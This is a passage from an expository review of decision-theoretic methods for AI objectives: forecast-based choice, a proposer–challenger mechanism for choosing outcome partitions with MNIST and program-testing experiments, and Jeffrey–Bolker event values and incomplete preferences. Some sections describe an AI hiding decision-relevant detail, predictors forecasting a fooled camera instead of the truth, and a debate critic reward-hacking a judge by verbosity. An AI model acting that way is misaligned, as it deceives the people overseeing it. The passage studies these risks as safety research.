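The predictors' rewards depend only on their forecasts and on which outcome occurred. Nobody has to rate that outcome, so the method still works if the outcome changes the principal's values. Those values matter earlier, when the principal compares forecasts. Because Hudson assumes complete and transitive preferences over distributions, the principal must be able to rank any two forecasts. If 20% of patients are forecast to die and 30% to be left disabled under one treatment, and 25% to die and 10% to be left disabled under another, the hospital must be able to choose between them. An individual may be unable to compare the two, and a group may have no transitive ranking of forecasts.

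In one respect, the requirement is weaker than having a utility function. No utility function fits people who make the usual choices in Allais's example, but their preferences can still be complete and transitive. If they are, the optimistic rule leads these people to the action they prefer. The proof for averaged forecasts doesn't cover these people.

Even a true forecast can mislead, because it predicts only what someone will observe. A forecast of a 95% chance that residents will report being satisfied doesn't show whether they will be content or afraid to complain. *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* treats this as a separate open problem. Solving it would require getting the model to explain what will cause the observations it predicts.

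### Judging a whole distribution

The same co-author raised a more basic objection in the exchange. Someone who pays an adviser by results has to judge only the outcome that occurred, but under Hudson's method the principal has to judge entire distributions, which are enormous in realistic cases. In the city with 20 yes-or-no features, each forecast consists of more than a million probabilities. People are also bad at reasoning about risk, so the search for the best action may find the one whose forecast merely looks best.

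For example, suppose one plan has a 5% chance of a serious accident. Another has a 0.1% chance of each of 200 accidents, all just as serious, of which at most one can happen. The second plan's total risk is 20%, but even if every probability in both forecasts is correct, a hurried reader may see only a long list of remote dangers and prefer the second plan.

Hudson replied that it is much safer for people to choose using forecasts than to leave the choice to a written utility function. Optimizing a utility function pushes constantly in one direction and can damage whatever its author forgot to include, while a person comparing forecasts has no such fixed direction. The co-author answered, rightly, that rewarding results can also leave the choice with the principal, so Hudson's argument is no reason to prefer the zero-sum rule.

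The objection about misreading is strongest when the principal searches a long list of forecasts. Picking the most attractive of a thousand favours those that are easiest to misread, but a hospital comparing two treatments and four outcomes runs little risk of this.

Hudson conceded in a comment on the later post that people already struggle to evaluate distributions over ten or more outcomes, and sometimes over fewer. The principal would need help deciding which distinctions deserve attention. Hudson and colleagues have since proposed having the predictors group the outcomes.

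## Letting the AI propose which outcomes to consider

Even with a symmetric scoring rule, someone has to choose which outcomes a forecast covers. Hudson and colleagues propose letting the AI choose, because an expert who knows what might happen can also work out which distinctions matter to the decision.

The AI proposes which outcomes to consider by choosing a partition, which divides the possible outcomes into groups and treats each group as a single outcome. For example, the group "the software fails" might cover hundreds of technical faults. Splitting a group adds detail to the forecast, and merging two groups removes it. People can't find the best partition by trying them all, because even ten outcomes can be partitioned in 115,975 ways.

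### Keeping or replacing the software

In Hudson and colleagues' main example, a company has to keep its old software or deploy a new version. An expert knows the chances of four outcomes:

| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the company | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Chance with the old system | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance with the new system | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% |

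With all four outcomes in view, the expected utilities are

old: 0.05 × 10 + 0.65 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.60

new: 0.45 × 10 + 0.30 × 9 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.20 × 0 = 7.45

so the company keeps the old system. When a forecast merges outcomes, the company assumes that each outcome in the group is equally likely. A "success" (exceeding or meeting the target) is then worth 9.5 and a "failure" 2.5. In a tie, the company keeps the old system.

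| Partition | Old system | New system | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | 7.60 | 7.45 | old |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.375 | old |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | new |
| One group containing everything | 6.00 | 6.00 | old |

Merging the two good outcomes doesn't change the company's choice, but merging the two failures as well reverses it. Major failures make up one in six of the old system's failures and four in five of the new system's. If the company is told only the chance of "failure", it compares 30% for the old system with 25% for the new one and prefers the new system.

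The utilities are there to make the example easy to follow. The method only requires a principal who can look at a forecast, even a coarse one, and choose an action.

### Settled and sufficient partitions

A principal might want the simplest partition that is settled, meaning that no further detail would change the choice. Or the principal might want the simplest partition that is sufficient, meaning that it leads to the same choice as full detail. Every settled partition is also sufficient, because splitting every group as far as possible gives full detail.

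In the software example, the partition into success, minor failure and major failure is settled. The only split left would separate exceeding the target from meeting it, and the company would still keep the old system. Putting all outcomes in a single group is sufficient, but only because the company keeps the old system in a tie, which happens to be the right choice. The single group isn't settled, because splitting it into success and failure would make the company switch. If the company deployed the new system in a tie, a sufficient partition would need at least two groups, such as "major failure" and "everything else", with which the old system comes out ahead by 7.6 to 6.4.

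A simple partition may not be sensible. Two other settled partitions also have three groups, so they are equally simple if simplicity just means having few groups. One merges exceeding the target with a minor failure, and the other merges it with a major failure. A board would find it strange to read that the new system has a 65% chance of either exceeding its target or failing badly, even though splitting that group wouldn't change the board's decision.

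Hudson and colleagues also consider a principal for whom reading takes effort. If this principal cares only about the outcome and the effort of reading, the simplest sufficient partition is at least as good as the simplest settled one, which is at least as good as full detail. A principal who also wants to know what may happen could reasonably prefer the settled partition.

### Why one AI is not enough

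Suppose the new system actually had a 75% chance of exceeding the target and no chance of merely meeting it, with the same chances of failure as before. Its expected utility would be 7.75, so the company should deploy it. But the forecast for success, minor failure and major failure would be the same as before, so the company would keep the old system. The company would then observe only the old system's performance, and would never learn that the AI had hidden the distinction between meeting the target and exceeding it.

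Hudson and colleagues proved that no scoring rule for a single AI avoids this problem for every principal. Some principals would take the same action whatever they learned, so the right partition for them is a single group, and the rule must give that partition the highest score. But then an AI advising any other principal can also get the highest score by reporting a single group, even when more detail would have changed the principal's choice. The proof wouldn't apply if the designer could write the principal's way of deciding into the rule, but the reason for asking an AI to predict was to avoid that work.

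### The second opinion mechanism

A second AI can check what the first left out. Suppose for now that a full forecast exists and both AIs know it, but reading it would take the principal a lot of effort. One AI, the proposer, reports a partition. The other, the challenger, either repeats it or splits some of its groups. The principal's choices under the two partitions then determine the rewards.

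Let S be a simplicity score between 0 and 1 that rises whenever groups merge. The proposer's reward is

2 × S(proposer's partition) − S(challenger's partition)

with 4 points deducted if the challenger's partition leads to a different choice. The challenger's reward is the negative of the proposer's. To apply this to the software example, let S be 1 minus a quarter for each group:

| Proposer's partition | Challenger's best reply | Proposer's reward |
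|---|---|---|
| One group | split success from failure, so the company switches to the new system | 1.5 − 0.5 − 4 = −3 |
| Success, failure | split the failures, so the company switches back to the old system | 1 − 0.25 − 4 = −3.25 |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | repeat it | 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 |
| All four outcomes | repeat it | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The challenger will change the choice if it can, because the 4 points outweigh any reward for simplicity. Otherwise it will repeat the partition, because useless splits lower its reward. The proposer expects this, so it reports the simplest partition for which no split could change the choice. Hudson and colleagues proved that in every equilibrium where both AIs reason this way, the proposer reports a simplest settled partition and the challenger repeats it.

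Once training reaches this equilibrium, the principal can consult the proposer without the challenger. The proof assumes that both AIs know how the principal decides and that the challenger will find a decisive split if one exists.

### Allowing a rebuttal

To get a sufficient partition instead, the principal lets the proposer respond to the challenger by splitting the groups further. The proposer's reward is then

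4 × S(original partition) − 2 × S(challenger's partition) + S(final partition)

with 4 points added if the challenger changed the choice and the proposer changed it back, and 8 points deducted if the final choice differs from the original one. The challenger again receives the negative.

Take the company that chooses the new system when there is a tie, and suppose the proposer reports two groups, "major failure" and "everything else". The company keeps the old system. The challenger could split off "exceeds target", leaving meeting the target and minor failure together in a group worth 7. The new system would then look better, by 6.95 to 6.80. But the proposer could then split that group too, giving the company full detail, and the company would go back to the old system. The proposer would earn 5.5 points, compared with 1.5 if the challenger had repeated the partition. The challenger's reward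 is the negative of the proposer's, so it repeats the partition.

If a proposer's partition leads to the wrong choice, the challenger can reveal full detail, which leaves the proposer no further split to make in its defence. In equilibrium, the proposer therefore reports a simplest sufficient partition.

### When nobody has a full forecast

If the outcomes are continuous or very numerous, nobody can write a full forecast for the AIs to simplify. For this case, Hudson and colleagues combine the second opinion mechanism with the zero-sum joint scoring rule, which rewards each predictor for being more accurate than its rival. The proposer reports a partition and a forecast for it. The challenger then makes its own forecast, either for the same partition or for a finer one. If it chooses a finer one, the proposer forecasts that too.

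A challenger might now falsify its forecast to change the principal's choice and win the 4 points. To prevent this, the mechanism gives accuracy more weight whenever the two forecasts for the same partition lead to different choices. The weight is high enough that a predictor reporting the truth expects to gain at least 8 points from a rival that doesn't.

Such weights can be very large. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and under the chosen action one predictor gives the first outcome a 50% chance while the other gives it 40%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.02, so the weight is 400. If 50% is correct, the honest predictor gains 88 points half the time and loses 72 the other half, for an average gain of 8. The incentive is right on average, but an AI could need many decisions to learn it. The proof also relies on the zero-sum rule's strongest assumption, that both predictors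 have the same beliefs.

### Recognising digits from a few pixels

Hudson and colleagues tested the second opinion mechanism on handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images with 784 pixels each. A model chose which pixels to reveal, and a small neural network acting as the judge tried to recognise the digit. Revealing a set of pixels groups all images with the same values for those pixels, so revealing another pixel splits the groups.

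A single model played every turn. It saw the previous pixels and could repeat them, add to them or choose a new set. Its reward rose if it chose fewer pixels or if its additions changed the judge's answer, and fell if additions on the next turn changed the answer again. The answer counted as changed if at least a quarter of the judge's probability moved from some digits to others.

After 400 training steps, the model revealed an average of 34.9 pixels for one image. When it had to choose one set of pixels for two images, it revealed 54.3. The judge recognised more than 98.5% of the digits in both cases. In one run, the model first learned to reveal more pixels, then cut back until it removed something important and the judge's accuracy fell. It briefly revealed more pixels before cutting back again with more success.

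These accuracy figures come closer to testing sufficiency than settledness, although the training was meant to produce settled partitions. Hudson and colleagues tested for settledness by adding as many as 32 pixels to each selection, chosen to change the judge's answer as much as possible, and comparing the new answer with the judge's answer for the whole image. Only 40.7% of the selections for single images and 17.9% of those for pairs passed.

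Stricter training raised the pass rate but required more pixels. When the researchers penalised the model if any of eight attempted additions changed the answer, and counted much smaller changes, 90.6% of the selections for single images passed, and the average number of pixels rose from 31.4 to 71.5. For pairs, the strictest training that still produced simpler selections had a pass rate of 83.5%, with an average of 125.9 pixels.

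The judge must also be hard to sway, or few short partitions will be settled. The researchers had trained theirs to withstand misleading selections of pixels. In a version with smaller images, they could find no additions that changed the judge's answer, and no other disqualifying fault, for 78% of the selections. Without that training, the figure fell to 34%.

### Choosing tests for computer programs

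The other experiments are closer to a practical use. A language model received two programs written for the same task and proposed tests to help a judge pick the better one. Meta's Code Llama models wrote the programs, of which 2,507 were faulty and 1,189 were correct. Every program passed at least half of the available tests. Programs that give the same results on a set of tests belong to the same group, so adding a test makes the partition finer.

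Hudson and colleagues compared twelve prompts in an experiment where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote tests and Claude Sonnet 5 judged pairs of faulty programs from the test results, without seeing the code. A plain request produced nearly 14 tests on average. Insisting on brevity reduced this to just under 2 but made the tests less useful to the judge. Prompts based on the second opinion or rebuttal mechanism balanced brevity and accuracy better. Opus wrote 2.5 tests on average when given one of these prompts, which explained the rebuttal rewards, and the judge chose correctly 86% of the time.

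In this experiment, Opus read a description of the game and made only the opening move, with no challenger. The result shows that describing the game is a good way to ask for a short, useful list, but not that the rewards produce one.

The researchers used the rewards to train eight open models from IBM's Granite, NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen families. Each model's judge was a copy of that model that could see the code and answered without reasoning first. The table gives results on problems the models had not trained on. Accuracy covers only pairs where one program was clearly better.

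| Model | Tests before training | Tests after | Judge correct before | Judge correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.02 | 3.32 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.39 | 3.58 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
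| Qwen 3.6 35B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.47 | 2.63 | 94.5% | 92.6% |

The number of tests fell for six of the eight models. Accuracy fell for seven of the eight, and the three models that cut the most tests lost 4 to 9 percentage points. Hudson and colleagues describe accuracy as close to flat because only Nemotron 3 Nano had a statistically significant drop, which seems a little generous. However, more than nine in ten answers from Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen 3.6 were malformed before training, so their starting figures come from relatively few answers.

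Hudson and colleagues think that the smallest model could not learn the game, while the most capable ones could already do the task with just a prompt. If so, training helps most when the task is hard for the model but not too hard for it to learn.

### A judge who misunderstands

Researchers can check a judge's answers about digits and programs against the right answers, but decisions about values have no such reference answers, so these mechanisms use the principal's choices instead. They reward an AI for pointing out anything that would change the principal's choice, whether or not it should.

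Suppose the old software's minor failures all expose a log file, while the new software's do not. The company doesn't know that the log contains patients' medical records, so it gives the exposure a utility of 5, like any other minor failure. If it knew, it would give the exposure a 2. The old software's expected utility would then be 6.85, and the company would deploy the new software. But while the company doesn't know this, splitting "log file exposed" from the other minor failures wouldn't change its choice, because it values them equally. The challenger would only lose points for simplicity by mentioning the log file.

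If the possible outcomes instead include "strangers can read patients' records", the company will understand immediately, and the challenger earns its 4 points by splitting that outcome off. The mechanisms can therefore find outcomes that people forgot to list but would care about once they heard of them, but don't correct people's misunderstanding of what a listed outcome would mean.

Full detail is also a questionable standard. A sufficient partition leads to the choice people would make after reading the most detailed forecast, which is the one they are most likely to misread. If the list of 200 possible accidents would lead a hurried reader to choose the riskier plan, a sufficient partition must lead to that plan too. Hudson and colleagues argue that short partitions leave the principal better off, but their argument assumes that the principal evaluates full detail correctly.

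Training is also difficult because someone has to judge a great many partitions. Hudson and colleagues suggest reducing this work with an AI that predicts the principal's choices. This AI would contain a learned version of the principal's values, and its errors would affect which details the other AIs learn to leave out.

### Knowledge that people cannot check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem similar to the one with the medical records, but harder. In its example, an AI guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show under each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good. Under some plan, a thief might take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. An AI that can predict the false picture presumably also represents the theft internally. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI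 to report such facts.

The obvious approach, training the AI on questions whose answers people can check, cannot distinguish an AI that reports what it knows from one that reports what people would believe, because both give the same answers to those questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) proves that this ambiguity can remain even with perfect feedback. Training may produce an AI that imitates the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes outside training and training doesn't favour any one of the AIs that perform optimally on it. The theorem does not rule out training methods that also examine the AI's internal workings.

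With the second opinion mechanism, the owner doesn't have to think of asking whether the camera is wrong, because the challenger gains by splitting "the camera shows the diamond" into "the diamond is there" and "a thief has it and the camera is wrong". But the split only helps if the forecast gives honest probabilities for both. When the AIs also supply the forecast, someone must observe the outcome to score it. An owner who relies on the camera will record the diamond as safe even if a thief has it, and the predictors will do best by forecasting that record.

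Research on debate, in which AIs argue before a judge, also shows that the results depend heavily on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Without a word limit, though, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims.

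A challenger that can only split outcomes or add tests has fewer ways to mislead than a critic that can write anything. It can't invent the result of running a program, although it can propose a test with the wrong expected answer. The debate experiments also used tasks with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from a persuasive argument when the question is a value judgement.

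## Preferences over events instead of complete worlds

Hudson and colleagues judged every short partition against a forecast in full detail. Real decisions may have no finest level of detail. Someone describing a software failure, for example, can always say more about whom it affected and how. A utility function assigns numbers to complete outcomes, so it seems to need complete descriptions, which nobody can write.

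Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argued that values don't have to attach to complete descriptions of the world. Demski was criticizing a view called reductive utility, in which an agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe and a utility function assigns each configuration a number that a computer could calculate. Demski's alternative attaches values to events, such as "the patient recovers". It draws on a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized soon afterwards.

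### The value of an event

An event can usually happen in several ways. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, its value is the average value of those ways, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B are incompatible events,

U(A or B) = [P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose a patient has a 45% chance of recovering fully, which the hospital values at 10, and a 15% chance of recovering with a lasting disability, which it values at 6. The value of "the patient recovers" is then

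(0.45 × 10 + 0.15 × 6) / 0.60 = 9

The hospital can add detail without changing this number. Suppose the disability leaves the patient either able to work (a 10% chance, valued at 7) or unable to work (a 5% chance, valued at 4). Weighted by probability, these values still average 6. The hospital could split each of these events again, and in Bolker's version the splitting can continue forever, because every possible event divides into smaller ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies this assumption by noting that any event can be split according to how a coin would land.

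Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes the same point with a refreshing swim among friends, which the statistician Leonard Savage had used as an example of an outcome. The swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the value of the swim, like that of a gamble, depends on how likely its possible results are.

The values of events therefore change with beliefs. If the doctors learn that full recovery and disability each have a 30% chance, the value of "the patient recovers" drops from 9 to 8, although the hospital still cares about the same things. To factor out the effect of beliefs, Schwarz turns to maximally specific propositions in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, but Bolker's theory has no such propositions.

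Assigning values to events makes it harder to have an AI supply the probabilities and people supply the values. If a hospital tells an AI that recovery is worth 9, that number depends partly on the hospital's own medical beliefs, so it will be wrong as soon as the AI has a better forecast. The hospital can instead value more specific events, whose values depend less on those beliefs, but then it has more events to value.

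Using these values to choose actions is also a problem, because the value of an event measures how welcome the news of it would be, and an action can be good news without causing anything good. In Broome's example, a selfish worker who thinks much like their colleagues is deciding whether to join a union. If the worker joins, the colleagues probably will too, and everyone will gain. But the worker's decision doesn't influence the colleagues, and joining costs money. Broome concludes that the theory is sound as an account of how good events are, even if it fails as an account of what to do. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a later defence of the Jeffrey–Bolker approach, notes that others have added causal decision rules to it.

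### When the physics changes

One of Demski's two main arguments is that people can keep their concepts when their physics changes. A utility function over physical configurations has to compute from the particles whether a patient has recovered. If the AI then adopts a better physics without those particles, the function no longer has any inputs. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains.

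In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent can have beliefs about patients as directly as it can about quarks. The event "the patient recovers" can keep its value when the AI's model of physics changes, and the AI only has to relearn how physical events relate to recovery.

The AI must still recognise recovery in its new model. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to translate between models. Suppose two photographs show the same coin, each grainy in its own way. Either photograph reveals whether the coin shows heads, and once we know that, neither helps us predict anything else about the other, so "heads" meets the conditions exactly. Most interesting concepts meet them only approximately, so an AI could still misplace the boundaries of "recovery".

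Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a review of Demski's post that the problem is real but found only a hint of a solution there. A full solution would need to specify the language that describes events and how observations change the events' values, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also thought that a utility function could still work after the AI's theory of physics changes. A designer can define the function on large-scale things, such as people and their health, and the AI can treat any new physics as a more detailed model of how those things behave.

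Demski replied that people have no fixed list of such things. An economist may describe a situation in terms of individuals and their satisfaction, while a hippie describes it in terms of good and bad energy. Someone who takes both descriptions seriously has philosophical work to do that may never end. Kosoy would instead treat people's preferences as changing over time and have the AI learn how they change.

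The commenter zulupineapple objected that the worlds in a utility function can be whatever models we choose, so nobody evaluates quarks. Demski answered that people can always add detail to a model, but conceded that the post had argued against only one view that includes utility functions.

The critics seem right about this argument. It counts against defining values on particles, which few designers would try. The city's 20-feature utility function is about hospitals and bridges, so a revolution in physics would not change its weights.

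### A button that must be pressed some day

Demski's other argument concerns goals that no computer can evaluate on a complete history of the world. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can write a history as a string of digits, with 1 for each day the agent presses the button and 0 for every other day.

A program that evaluates histories can read only finitely many digits before it returns a value. Suppose it returns −10 after reading a thousand zeros. The agent might still press the button on day 1,001, which would make the history worth 10. If the program instead keeps reading until it finds a 1, it will never return a value for the all-zeros history. So no program can compute the value of every history, even approximately.

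An agent that values events doesn't need to evaluate whole histories. It needs only a probability p that it will press the button at some time, which gives an expected value of 20p − 10. Suppose it starts with a 1/4 chance of pressing on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, which leaves a 1/2 chance of never pressing. After n days without a press, the chance that it ever will is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ):

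| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 5 | 1/33 | −9.4 |

Each estimate takes one line of arithmetic, and the agent can see that pressing now would be worth 10.

Kosoy showed that whether this is easy depends on the probabilities in the example. Suppose that on day 1 someone picks a computer program at random, and that the button is pressed on the day the program finishes running, if it ever does. Anyone can simulate this world day by day. But the chance that the button is ever pressed is the chance that a random program eventually stops, which is called Chaitin's constant. No algorithm can compute this number to arbitrary accuracy, so the value of the event is uncomputable, just as the utility function was.

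Demski hopes to handle such cases with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It revises the probabilities so that no easily computed strategy for betting against them can keep winning money. But Demski admits that if waiting brings some benefit, an agent of this kind could put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will do so one day.

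Kosoy also finds such goals strange, because there may be no best plan. If each day of waiting adds a small bonus, pressing the button tomorrow is always better than pressing it today, but never pressing it is worst of all. Demski answers that some people may have goals like this, and that an AI should then keep its losses small and press the button when people tell it to.

Zulupineapple proposed a simpler fix, a utility function with only two outcomes, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". Any computer can read this function because it is a table of two numbers. Demski objected that an agent sees only one day at a time, so two outcomes are too few to describe what it observes. But the AI's predictions can include the days even if the utility function doesn't. The only difficulty is then the probability that the button is ever pressed, and Kosoy's example shows that the Jeffrey–Bolker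 theory has the same difficulty. Demski replied that anyone who separates the predictions from the utility function in this way has already begun to reason about events.

### What a ranking of events leaves open

The values in Jeffrey's formula come from preferences, as utilities do in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Bolker proved that suitable values and probabilities exist if a person's ranking of all possible events is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies two more axioms. One of these, Averaging, requires that "A or B" rank between A and B when one is better than the other, and equal to both when they are equally good.

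The other axiom, Impartiality, concerns probabilities. Suppose someone likes snow and fog equally and likes sun more. If they find "snow or sun" exactly as good as "fog or sun", they must think snow and fog equally likely, because if snow were likelier, "snow or sun" would offer a lower chance of sun. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result when sun is replaced by any other event that is incompatible with snow and fog and is better or worse than they are. Jeffrey conceded that "the axiom is there because we need it".

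In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, events keep the probabilities a person actually assigns them, so the person doesn't have to rank artificial gambles. Theories built on lotteries require people to rank gambles such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads and a storm if it lands tails, although no coin controls the weather.

However, a ranking of events reveals less than a ranking of lotteries. Suppose Ann and Bill care only about whether a reform turns out well, middling or badly:

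| | Well | Middling | Badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probabilities | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ann's values | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Bill's probabilities | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Bill's values | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

If they agree about everything else, they rank all events in the same order. For example, both find "well or badly" and "middling" equally good. Now suppose an AI convinces them that some version of the reform is equally likely to turn out well or badly. Ann values it at 0, the same as a guaranteed middling result. Bill values it at −0.67 and would much rather have the middling result. An AI that knew only their ranking couldn't tell which of them it was advising. It would also have to ask how likely they think events are. The philosopher James Joyce has proposed adding such beliefs to the theory for this purpose.

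The same looseness makes it harder to combine the preferences of a group. Harsanyi's theorem derives a group's utility function by adding up those of its members, and Broome found that its proof needs two very strong assumptions in this setting. One is that for any event and any person, some event is exactly as good or bad for that person and neutral for everyone else. Most people rank nuclear war near the bottom, so for each of them there would have to be an equally terrible event that is neutral for everyone else. The other is that nobody's values have an upper or lower limit, which rules out alternative descriptions like Ann's and Bill's. Broome gave counterexamples showing that neither assumption is enough without the other.

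If the members already agree on all probabilities, it is enough to make the much weaker assumption that each person cares about something to which the others are indifferent. A group that accepted one AI's forecasts about everything would satisfy the agreement condition. But Broome suspects that the theorem may work in other theories only because they require people to rank gambles that could never take place.

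### How many judgments remain

The Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't require complete worlds, but it still requires a complete ranking of events. Any group of the city's million or so outcomes is an event, so the number of events has 315,653 digits. Jeffrey's formula gives the value of every event once the city has supplied a probability and a value for each outcome, but the city must still supply about a million values. If events can always be divided into more specific ones, no finite list can include them all.

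A hospital choosing between two drugs only has to compare those two options, as in Hudson's method. Jeffrey's theory adds a standard for rough values, which the hospital can state now and check against finer values later.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theory to show when such refinement is worthwhile. Suppose a hospital values "operate" at 6 without having compared keyhole surgery with open surgery. It suspects that one is worth 8 and the other 4 but doesn't know which, and it would be equally likely to use either. If it compares them first, it can choose the better one and get 8. London and Mohseni proved that refining one's preferred action always has a positive expected value if refining uses no resources, the two versions might differ in value, and the current value equals the average one expects to find. If refining does use resources,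 people should continue only while the expected gain exceeds the value of those resources. The gain comes from being able to choose between the versions, which splitting "the patient recovers" more finely doesn't make possible.

A theory of coarse descriptions doesn't have to use probabilities. In *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, Piermont and Pivato (2024) consider people who judge each description by the worst thing that would fit it. Such a person prefers "an apple" to "a banana" if the worst banana is worse than every apple. They prove that any ranking of descriptions that satisfies two axioms corresponds to some ranking of complete outcomes, even if no description picks out a single outcome. But they too start from a complete and transitive ranking of all the descriptions.

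Valuing events doesn't in itself require complete preferences. According to a reply in the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one can keep events as the things people value and weaken the axioms, as the philosopher Richard Bradley has done for people with incomplete preferences.

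## Objectives that leave some options unranked

People with incomplete preferences cannot rank some pairs of options. They don't prefer either option, but they don't consider the two equally good. The Completeness axiom rules this out, and so does Hudson's assumption that the principal can rank any two forecasts. If an AI's objective could have the same gaps, people could skip the comparisons they can't make.

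A hospital that has to treat a patient today will pick some treatment, whether or not it thinks that treatment is better than the alternatives. This weakens a common defence of Completeness, described in *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), that people do choose in the end.

### The small-improvement test

Suppose that under treatment A, 20% of patients die and 30% survive with a disability. Under treatment B, 25% die and 10% survive with a disability. A hospital's ethics committee can't decide which is better and wonders whether they are equally good.

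The small-improvement test can show whether the committee regards A and B as equally good. It compares B with a treatment A+, which is like A except that it leaves 29% of patients disabled instead of 30%. A+ is clearly better than A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But the committee is torn between more deaths and more disabilities, and one fewer disabled patient in a hundred is unlikely to settle that. If the committee still can't choose between A+ and B, it doesn't regard A and B as equally good.

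The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this test to argue that "better", "worse" and "equally good" don't cover every case. Chang thinks A and B are comparable but "on a par", and argues against calling them incomparable by considering a much worse version of A, under which 60% of patients die. This version is clearly worse than B and therefore comparable with it. Many small improvements would turn it into A, and Chang finds it implausible that a single small improvement could make two comparable treatments incomparable. Critics answer that the same reasoning would prove that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap of sand. Some, including Broome, think "better" is just vague in such cases. An AI's designer can leave this dispute open, because on each of these views there is no fact that A is better or that B is.

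A more practical doubt is that the committee may have a complete ranking but report it unreliably. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) acknowledges that people's preferences change even over very short periods, which could be random error. But they also change systematically with how the options are presented, which random error doesn't explain.

### Several utility functions at once

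A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. One option then ranks above another only if every function in the set gives it a higher expected utility. Suppose the committee values death at 0 and full health at 1, but agrees only that life with the disability is worth between 0.6 and 0.9:

| | Die | Disabled | Healthy | Expected utility at 0.6 | Expected utility at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
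| A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.680 | 0.770 |
| A+ | 20% | 29% | 51% | 0.684 | 0.771 |
| B | 25% | 10% | 65% | 0.710 | 0.740 |

A+ beats A at both ends of the range. B beats both of them at 0.6 and loses to both at 0.9, so it stays unranked against them. A would beat B throughout the range if it were improved enough to leave fewer than 22.5% of patients disabled, with the others recovering fully.

The committee only has to supply a range, which is easier than choosing an exact number. The city that described its outcomes by 20 features could likewise give a range for each of its 20 weights. To check whether one plan is better than another, the AI would give every feature the weight in its range least favourable to the first plan and see whether that plan still scored higher. Ranges don't help with a feature that the city forgot to include.

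Sets of utility functions also have odd consequences for gambles. Suppose the city has one utility function that stresses health and another that stresses nature. The first assigns 3 to a clinic, 0 to a park, and 1 to a small project that helps both health and nature a little. The second assigns them 0, 3, and 1. A coin toss between the clinic and the park has an expected utility of 1.5 under both functions, so the city prefers the toss to the small project, even though it prefers neither the clinic nor the park to the small project.

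An axiom called Negative Dominance allows a preference for one gamble over another only if some possible result of the first is better than some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that this axiom conflicts with Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options. A designer who leaves such gaps in an AI's objective therefore has to give up one of the two axioms.

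### An argument from population ethics

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have exact objectives at all. The argument relies on theorems from population ethics, the study of how good it is for different numbers of people to exist at different levels of welfare. One of them, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, has four conditions, which all assume that other things are equal:

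- Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- Inequality Aversion: take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any population at the high level. There is some larger population at the low level such that putting everyone from both populations at the middle level would be at least as good.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
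- Dominance Addition: raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make things worse.

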